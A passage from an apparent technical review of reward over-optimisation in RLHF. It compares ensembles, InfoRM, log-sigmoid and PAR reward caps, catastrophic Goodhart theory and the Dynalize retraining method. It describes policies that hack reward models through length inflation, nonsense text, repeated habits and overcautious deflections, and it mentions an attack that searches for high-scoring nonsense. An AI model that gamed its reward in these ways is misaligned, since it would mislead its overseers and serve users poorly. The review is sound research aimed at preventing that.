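Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 4 and the other two score it at -2 because of a flaw in it. The average is 2.8 and the variance is 5.76.

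| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| 1 | -0.40 | -0.08 |
| 0.1 | -1.84 | -26.0 |

At β = 0.1 the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score of any member, so using it at that strength would punish disagreement much more than the evidence warrants. The derivation uses one β for both the adversary and the KL penalty, but the paper notes that this is for simplicity and that the two could differ.

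Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its members share. If all ten reward models learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all give a very long response a high score. The variance will be small, so no rule based on disagreement will lower the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, partly because the members shared failures. A penalty on all extreme scores would limit the damage in this case, though it would also limit the scores of good responses.

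Score-centring penalties pull reward models' scores towards zero, which makes scores from different models comparable before they are combined in an ensemble. The logistic loss leaves the zero point arbitrary, so two models that agree on every margin might score the same response at 2 and 12. An ensemble that takes the lower score would then always use the first model, and the second would add nothing.

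Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model, called InfoRM. It compresses each response into a short list of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution whose means and variances the network chooses, and calculates the score from that list. The training loss is the logistic loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. For each number with mean m and variance v, the penalty is proportional to

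(m² + v - 1 - log v)/2.

When v is 1, the penalty is 0.5 for a mean of 1 and 4.5 for a mean of 3. This encourages the network to discard any detail of the response that does not help predict preferences. Like BSR, the penalty pulls values towards zero, but it acts on the internal representation of each response, and one response cannot offset another.

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses in which the policy was exploiting the reward model, for example by being needlessly repetitive or overcautious. In InfoRM's compressed representation, these responses lay far from the reference policy's responses, while the policy's normal responses did not. This pattern held across four language models and fifteen datasets, but did not appear in the representations of a standard reward model.

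Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a second penalty from the score during reinforcement learning, proportional to the Mahalanobis distance of each response from the reference policy's responses. This distance measures shifts in standard deviations, so it accounts for how much the responses normally vary in each direction. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second. A high-scoring response keeps nearly all its reward if it resembles the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism about uncertain rewards.

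They trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The table gives wins and losses for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 71.1% to 13.4% | 69.7% to 5.9% |
| InfoRM against an averaged ensemble | 34.8% to 22.0% | 49.6% to 19.9% |
| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 62.1% to 14.7% | 29.7% to 37.8% |
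| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 31.5% to 28.1% | 34.8% to 19.6% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 64.8% to 11.3% | 33.9% to 27.1% |

InfoRM's largest wins came against a standard reward model with no KL penalty, a weak baseline because nothing restrains the policy. When Miao and colleagues added a KL penalty to training with the standard model, it beat InfoRM on harmlessness, though only narrowly with Llama 3 8B. With Qwen, InfoRM regained the lead on harmlessness prompts only when the distance penalty also restrained its policy. On these prompts, restraining the policy mattered at least as much as improving the reward model.

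## Capping the reward when it is used

A developer can also keep the logistic loss and transform the reward model's scores before using them to train the policy. The transformation rises steeply over ordinary scores and levels off at high ones. It preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so with a single reward model it cannot change which response best-of-n picks, but it can change the policy that reinforcement learning produces.

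### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their function from a goal. They want the policy to write what the reference policy would write on the occasions when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × P(good | y).

With β at 1, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^u. If u = log P(good | y), this policy matches the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. For other values of β, the same reward gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β), which favours good responses more strongly when β is small.

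A single score has no fixed zero, so it cannot give the probability that a response is good. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If that reference response scores r_ref, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of σ(r - r_ref), and the reward becomes

u = log σ(r - r_ref).

The reward u is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, for a comparison in which the new response should beat the reference. If z = r - r_ref is the centred score, the slope of u is 1/(1 + e^z). A response scoring well below the reference therefore gains almost a full point of reward for each extra point of score, while one scoring well above it gains almost nothing.

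Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice much difference between them, but with β at 1, the raw scores multiply the second's probability relative to the first by about 10. The transformed scores multiply it by only 1.01. For two poor responses that beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time, both kinds of score multiply the better one's relative probability by about 10.

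The transformation also limits the damage from a badly overrated response. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand bad response scores 10 points above all the others. With raw scores and β = 1, the best policy produces it 96% of the time. With transformed scores, this falls to 0.2% if r_ref is the score that the other responses share. The reason is that, when two responses both score at or above r_ref, training can change the odds of one against the other by at most a factor of two. For other values of β the limit is 2^(1/β), so at β = 0.1 it is 1,024, and the best policy produces the bad response 51% of the time.

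### At the same distance from the reference policy

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property and used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model with many different KL penalties. For harmlessness, the reference response was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores from 64 sampled responses to each prompt.

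Policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates than policies trained on raw scores at every KL divergence compared, so the advantage did not come merely from keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The result was the same whether the judge was a separate PaLM 2 model or a larger language model trained on the same preference data.

The first judge's test of helpfulness somewhat favoured the transformation, because it counted a response as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses, and the transformed reward trains the policy to do almost exactly that. But Wang and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, and the PaLM 2 judge instead compared responses with ordinary samples from the starting policy.

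They also looked for habits that earn reward without improving the answer. Policies trained on raw scores often formatted helpful answers as lists and answered sensitive questions by advising the user to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much less common in policies trained on transformed scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness, and neither helped alone. Subtracting r_ref from the raw score made no difference, as expected. Taking the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref made the policy worse. The zero point of the raw scores is arbitrary, so the log-sigmoid may flatten the rewards for one prompt while the responses are still poor, and have no effect on the rewards for another.

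With two reward models, a transformation can change which response scores highest. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their summed raw scores are equal. Summing the transformed scores corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so it favours the response that is good on both. The transformation improved results even with best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, its advantage over a weighted sum of raw scores was largest at high KL divergences, where the policies trained on raw scores had started to get worse.

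### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses σ(r - r_ref) as the reward, averaged over several responses from the reference policy. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the reference policy. IPO also maximises a win rate, but PAR still uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

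| Centred score | -4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid reward | -4.02 | -0.69 | -0.13 | -0.018 | -0.0003 |
| Its slope | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| PAR reward | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| Its slope | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The two functions differ mainly below the reference. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so it continues to give the policy a strong incentive to improve its worst responses. PAR is flat at both ends, so it gives the policy little incentive to improve responses far below the reference. Fu and colleagues are less concerned about this because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so most centred scores are initially near zero, where PAR is steepest.

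Their main comparison used Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They trained each policy with PPO for one pass at a β of only 0.005, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting policy's. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0 and are adjusted for length. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

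| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Squared (ℓ2) penalty in reward model training | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Length-related part of the score removed (ODIN) | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Scores standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
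| Scores clipped to one deviation from running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

A win rate of 0.1% means the policy had stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". The table compares policies at the end of training, not at their best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint's win rate. They say its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time.

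Clipping failed completely, but this seems to be weak evidence against a fixed cap. The clip kept scores within one standard deviation of a running mean, so its ceiling would have risen as the policy learned to earn higher scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues gave the score a fixed ceiling, such as 5 points. The lower ceilings reduced the raw score the policy reached and raised its win rate. Increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

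*LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason over long documents, using a reward with no lower limit. In a small test, clipping the reward at -1 raised the model's score on a long-document benchmark from 36.2% to 37.0%. This is weak evidence about over-optimisation, because the reward does not come from a preference model and a floor limits only punishments.

It is unclear how much PAR's curved shape helps, because the rescaled policy came within four percentage points of PAR without one. Rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so a one-point difference in score counts the same at the top as at the bottom. If the range were 20 points, dividing by it would have the same effect on the best policy as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Much of the benefit of both methods may therefore come from making rewards smaller when β is very low. The table has no policy trained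 on raw scores with a well-chosen β, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

### Unreliable scores or an unstable critic

Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for why high rewards do harm. One, the usual account of over-optimisation, is that the reward model's high scores are unreliable, so the policy gains reward in that range without improving.

The other concerns the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward a partly written response will eventually earn. The policy learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. The critic trains with a squared loss, so a few very large rewards produce very large errors and disrupt its predictions, which makes the policy's updates erratic. In the experiments, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

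They support this explanation with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 - γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Apart from the KL penalty, PAR gives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each response, so the variance of that reward is at most 0.25.

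Results from other models also point to the critic. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on about 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using GPT-5-nano as the judge.

- With Gemma2-2B, the raw-score policy's win rate started to decline after about 10,000 steps while its score kept rising.
- With Gemma2-9B, the score rose without any real improvement between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps. The score itself then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero.
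- Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in a similar way with raw scores, while its win rate stayed above 60% with PAR.
- Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward.

Only the first of these is purely over-optimisation. When the score collapses too, the policy is failing even at the task it was trained for, and an unstable critic is a plausible cause. PAR can prevent this failure without making the reward model's high scores more reliable.

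PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as support for the critic explanation, but GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which removes the problem of large rewards.

A reward with a maximum can still be over-optimised. One of the rejected functions, 1/(1 + e^(-3(x - 3))), is almost flat near zero, rises steeply around 3 and levels off at 1. The policy trained with it improved slowly at first and later over-optimised. If x is the centred score, this function comes within 0.005 of its maximum at 4.8 points, and PAR does so at 5.3. With β at 0.005, pushing scores far beyond those points would gain the best policy little under either function. The difference in results must therefore come largely from the course of training, which formulas for the best policy do not describe.

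To check GPT-5-nano's judgments, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons between PAR policies and the starting policy. They preferred the PAR responses 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano. This makes the automated win rates more believable, although no human rated responses from the raw-score policies.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the score

A theoretical argument for capping comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They split the score into true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference policy's responses have extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t,

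e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, a distribution in which this probability falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their theorem states that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To prove it, set the average score to zero and choose a very high threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

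(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)).

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so dividing by t takes the whole expression to zero.

The table shows the cost of raising the average score by about 10 points in this way.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(X > t) = e^(-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
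| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

The policy with the heavy tail behaves normally 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise writes something with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is so small. Almost all of the gain in score is then error, and they call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow.

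To see whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails, they examined Starling 7B and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, but still consistent with a light tail.

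They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text. But it was so improbable that training the model to write it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models. However, random samples cannot reveal very rare responses, and a better search might find higher scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, TOMPA, that searches directly for token patterns and finds nonsense with abnormally high scores.

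Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite of capping by stretching the scores. They raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign, so at the eighth power a score of 2 became 256 and a score of 0.5 became 0.004. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With stretched scores and a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, more clearly at higher powers.

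This is direct evidence that the relative gaps between scores can cause over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, because stretching the scores does not change their order and GRPO removes their overall scale. But the stretching was far more extreme than the difference between any two commonly used losses, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a cap would reverse the effect.

Their own remedy replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises a large increase in any response's probability much more heavily. With the second-order version, the penalty for the heavy-tailed policy in the last row of the table would be about 18 nats instead of 0.0003. In the experiments with this remedy, the gold score usually rose and then levelled off. A developer can therefore limit the effect of extreme scores by constraining the policy as well as by changing the reward.

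### What a cap can and cannot cure

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a policy 0.02 nats from the reference can gain at most 0.1. The cap must apply to each response. If it applied only to the policy's average score, rare, enormous scores could raise that average to the cap, and the KL penalty would then discourage any further change, including real improvement.

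Ordinary over-optimisation can still occur when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β improves the policy without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues found the opposite in practice. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality.

In their example of such dependence, true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly if their quality is below -1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to the rest. Responses scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those scoring above 4 average 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large errors.

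This example also shows how a cap could help with light-tailed errors. If every score above a ceiling counts as equal to it, then as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that reach the ceiling. A ceiling of 1 gives an average quality of 0.74 and a KL divergence of 1 nat, while a ceiling of 4 gives 0.32 and 4 nats. The benefit therefore depends on the ceiling, and a developer cannot find the best ceiling from the scores alone.

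The KL penalty still matters under a cap. Every response that reaches the cap gets the same reward, so without the penalty, a policy that writes only the worst of these responses scores as well as one that writes only the best.

A cap's main advantage over a hinge or squared loss is that it applies to every response the policy writes, whereas those losses apply only to training pairs. In the earlier example of a reward model that gives one point for every 100 words, 1,000 extra words add 10 points to the score. Under PAR, if the shorter answer scores the same as the reference, those extra words add only 0.5 to the reward. The first 100 add 0.23 and the last 100 add less than 0.0001. The policy would still learn to write somewhat longer answers, because the cap, unlike a change to training, cannot correct the reward model's preference for length.

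In Fu and colleagues' table, the results for a squared penalty in reward model training come closest to a direct comparison between restraining the reward model during training and capping the reward when it is used. PAR, which caps the reward, prevented the collapse, but the penalty did not. However, they tried the penalty at only one strength, and it is not the same as a hinge or squared loss on the margin.

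A cap also discards real differences among the best responses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains or losses can matter more than everything else. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

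## Whether flatter scores reduce over-optimisation or only slow training

A loss that keeps scores close together can make a policy look safer just by slowing its training. After the same number of steps, the policy has moved less from the reference policy and has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model. A developer could get the same result with the ordinary loss by stopping sooner.

Two comparisons can distinguish a better reward model from slower training. The first compares gold scores at the same KL divergence. The second compares the best gold score that each loss reaches at any KL divergence, with β tuned separately for each loss.

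### A loss that wins at equal steps and ties at equal KL

The numbers in this example are invented. Two losses produce reward models that are equally good guides, so the gold score follows the same curve for both:

R(d) = d(1 - 0.5 log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This is the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning. The ordinary loss moves the policy by one unit of d every 100 steps, and the flatter loss moves it by half a unit.

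| Steps | Ordinary loss: KL | Ordinary loss: gold score | Flatter loss: KL | Flatter loss: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.23 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 600 | 36 | 0.62 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 800 | 64 | -0.32 | 16 | 1.23 |

Both policies have a gold score of 1.31 at a KL divergence of 4, peak at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4, and score 1.23 when it reaches 16. Comparing them at a single step count would hide this match, because the ordinary loss gives the higher gold score at 200 steps, while the flatter loss gives more than double the ordinary loss's score at 600.

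If the flatter loss had improved the reward model, the curve itself would be different. With 0.4 in the formula instead of 0.5, the peak would rise to 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20, which is higher than the ordinary loss reaches at any stopping time.

Slowing the policy down still has some practical value. In the example, the gold score stays above 1.2 for about 260 steps with the ordinary loss and 525 with the one that flattens scores, so a developer who can't measure true quality is more likely to stop training during that period. A lower learning rate could do the same.

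Comparing losses only at equal KL divergence can mislead. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n but eventually reached a higher peak gold score. They point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while small, targeted changes can alter its behaviour greatly. Comparing two losses under the same optimisation method is safer, but one loss could still use more KL divergence and reach a higher peak. Comparing peaks can also mislead, because trying more values of β and more checkpoints raises the best result by luck. Each loss should therefore get the same number of tries.

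### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves the gold score at a given KL divergence or only slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty weights. The gold score levelled off earlier with a penalty, but at any given KL divergence it was the same as without one, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen an improvement that was absent from the gold score.

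They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its own recent version. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

The finding matters for loss functions because halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. With plain gradient steps, halving the scores also halves the size of each step. Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradients. This mostly cancels the reduction in step size, leaving only the larger effective β. Without a KL penalty, halving the scores should then change almost nothing. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that rescaling their proxies would probably not have affected reinforcement learning.

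If their result on the KL penalty holds more widely, a loss that shrinks all scores by the same factor cannot raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. To do that, a loss has to shrink some gaps between scores more than others or change which responses score highest.

### What the earlier comparisons held equal

Few of the comparisons between losses, penalties and caps pass either test.

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* plots win rates against KL divergence for DPO, IPO and SLiC, so it does take KL into account.
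- Tang and colleagues recorded the KL divergence of every checkpoint for all six of their losses.
- Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared log-sigmoid rewards with raw scores at the same KL divergence.
- Calandriello and colleagues tuned β and chose the best checkpoint for each loss, which compares peaks but not results at equal KL.
- Wu and colleagues compared RePO with other methods at the best settings they found for each, without matching KL.
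- Hong and colleagues plotted the gold score against training time, so they did not control for KL.
- Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other rewards at the end of training and at a single β.
- Chowdhury and colleagues reported only the final gold score of their PPO policies.
- Nishimori and colleagues reported one win rate for each loss and noise level, all at the same β.
- The eight-loss Skywork comparison and the Llama 2 margin ablation trained no policies, so they had no KL divergence to control.

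### Low reward variance and slow improvement

Flattening scores can also have a drawback. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two randomly chosen responses. If a policy writes only two responses, equally often, and their scores differ by 2 points, the variance is 1.

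Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy to improve by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(-1/3),

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score, however accurate the reward model is. When likely responses have nearly equal scores, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also grows slowly, so training can't quickly escape from this flat region.

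The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It limits how fast the policy can improve but not the best gold score it can eventually reach.

Razin and colleagues prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly, even though a perfectly accurate one can be slow. Suppose a reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and scores all the others near zero, in the reverse of their correct order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy can quickly learn to write the good response. The theorem applies to policies that can adjust the probability of each response separately.

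To test these ideas, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained Pythia policies with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened version of the gold model that ranked the responses to each prompt in the same order. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

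| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83, compared with -0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the flattened gold model contributes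 to the negative values.

Razin and colleagues also flattened the scores in a way that no ordinary loss would. They multiplied the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts and left the rest unchanged, so the policy learned almost nothing from the flattened half. They report similar trends for other shares of prompts and other factors. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training, and in preliminary tests, multiplying every reward by a constant did not change the trends. The experiment is therefore evidence about uneven flattening, where a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

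The comparison changes when the results are plotted against KL divergence, because the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score at a lower divergence. With long enough training against a proxy, the gold score also levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training was faster early on with the less accurate proxies, but this does not make them safer to optimise.

Razin and colleagues suggest that training reward models to produce wider margins, the opposite of penalising confidence, might raise the variance. They did not test this, and one of their results shows the risk. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy they tried. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in proxy score but, because it was inaccurate, not in gold score.

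*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* identifies another way that narrow gaps between scores can slow training. In its simplest setting, the push towards a response is proportional to the response's probability times its lead over the average score. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 0.3 and a lead of 0.5, while the best response has a probability of 0.01 and a lead of 1. The push towards the mediocre response is 15 times as strong, so the policy moves towards it first, and the paper proves that the policy can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre response too low can therefore speed up improvement. A loss or cap that brings the scores of mediocre and excellent responses closer together would tend to slow improvement.

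### Accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

Comparisons on RewardBench would be enough to choose between losses if benchmark accuracy predicted how good a policy would be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models built from Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement in gold score a policy lost by training on the proxy instead.

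Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this loss fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that ranking the policies by accuracy gave exactly the right order. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Part of this variation may come from how far the policies moved, because Wen and colleagues ran PPO with the same settings each time and did not match KL divergences.

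They also tested whether calibration predicts policy quality, which is more relevant to the case for restrained losses. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a reward model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are right. Its rank correlation with the policy quality lost was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same test data. If exaggerated confidence were the main reason policies fail, calibration should have predicted the lost quality much better. However, best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, and PPO had no KL penalty, so exaggerated scores could do little harm in either case. The result shows that calibration is a poor guide to ranking errors, but does not settle whether it matters when a developer trains with a fixed KL penalty weight, β.

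All ten reward models were trained with a loss that penalised squared scores, but this did not prevent over-optimisation in best-of-n. With one choice of gold model, gold scores fell for nearly every proxy as n grew, while with another they hardly fell at all, even among pairs with similar accuracy. The experiment included no reward model trained without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty helped.

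Accuracy on test pairs was a better predictor for PPO when the preferred responses came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from the middle, while pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and so depends more on the order of the best responses. A benchmark that mostly pairs good responses with poor ones would miss errors in that order.

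Newer studies mostly agree with these findings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores for 113 reward models strongly predict results with best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) finds that a higher RewardBench score does not always lead to better results on Arena Hard, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more. Responses tended to keep getting longer during training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

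*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out a judgement of the responses. They had similar benchmark accuracy, and the reward rose steadily when either was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. One of the resulting policies kept improving on outside tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

Better benchmarks may narrow this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do. But any fixed set of responses will leave out most of what a policy might learn to write.

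*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* offers a reason why such omissions may matter only late in training. It proves that scoring errors have almost no effect if the starting policy is unlikely enough to write the responses they fall on. The maximum probability allowed for those responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the paper's bound, with response features of length 1, doubling the training time from 1 unit to 2 makes it about 22,000 times smaller.

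### Retraining on the exploits a policy has found

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can find responses that exploit the reward model and train it to score them lower. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, as part of their work on a method called Dynalize. They trained 35-billion-parameter Qwen policies for 200 steps on clinical counselling and creative writing, using Bradley-Terry reward models trained on human preferences.

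With the reward model alone, the score kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The counselling policy began about 60% of its replies with "Okay". Almost every story by the creative writing policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Dynalize looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses and may describe a new habit that the reward model seems to reward. A second language model then checks each response for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 from the response's reward for each one it finds.

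| | Counselling: peak | Counselling: step 200 | Writing: peak | Writing: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Baldo and colleagues report results by training step, not at equal KL. But the higher peaks are evidence that Dynalize does more than slow training, because a slower run along the same curve would reach the same peak. The main counselling results may be biased, since the language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark. With a different judge, the counselling peak still rose from 3.85 to 4.13.

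They then retrained the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 new pairs based on the discovered habits to the original 30,000 or so training examples. In each new pair, the preferred response showed none of the habits and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected response showed at least one. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against the retrained model still over-optimised. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it developed were new.

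This suggests that a reward model can make many ranking errors that don't show up in its test accuracy, and that correcting the known ones leaves others for a policy to exploit. A loss that only narrows the gaps between scores would not correct these errors, since the responses that exploit the reward model would still rank highest. The evidence is limited to one round of retraining on one task. The new pairs may also have carried over some of the old reward model's errors, because that model helped to choose the preferred responses.

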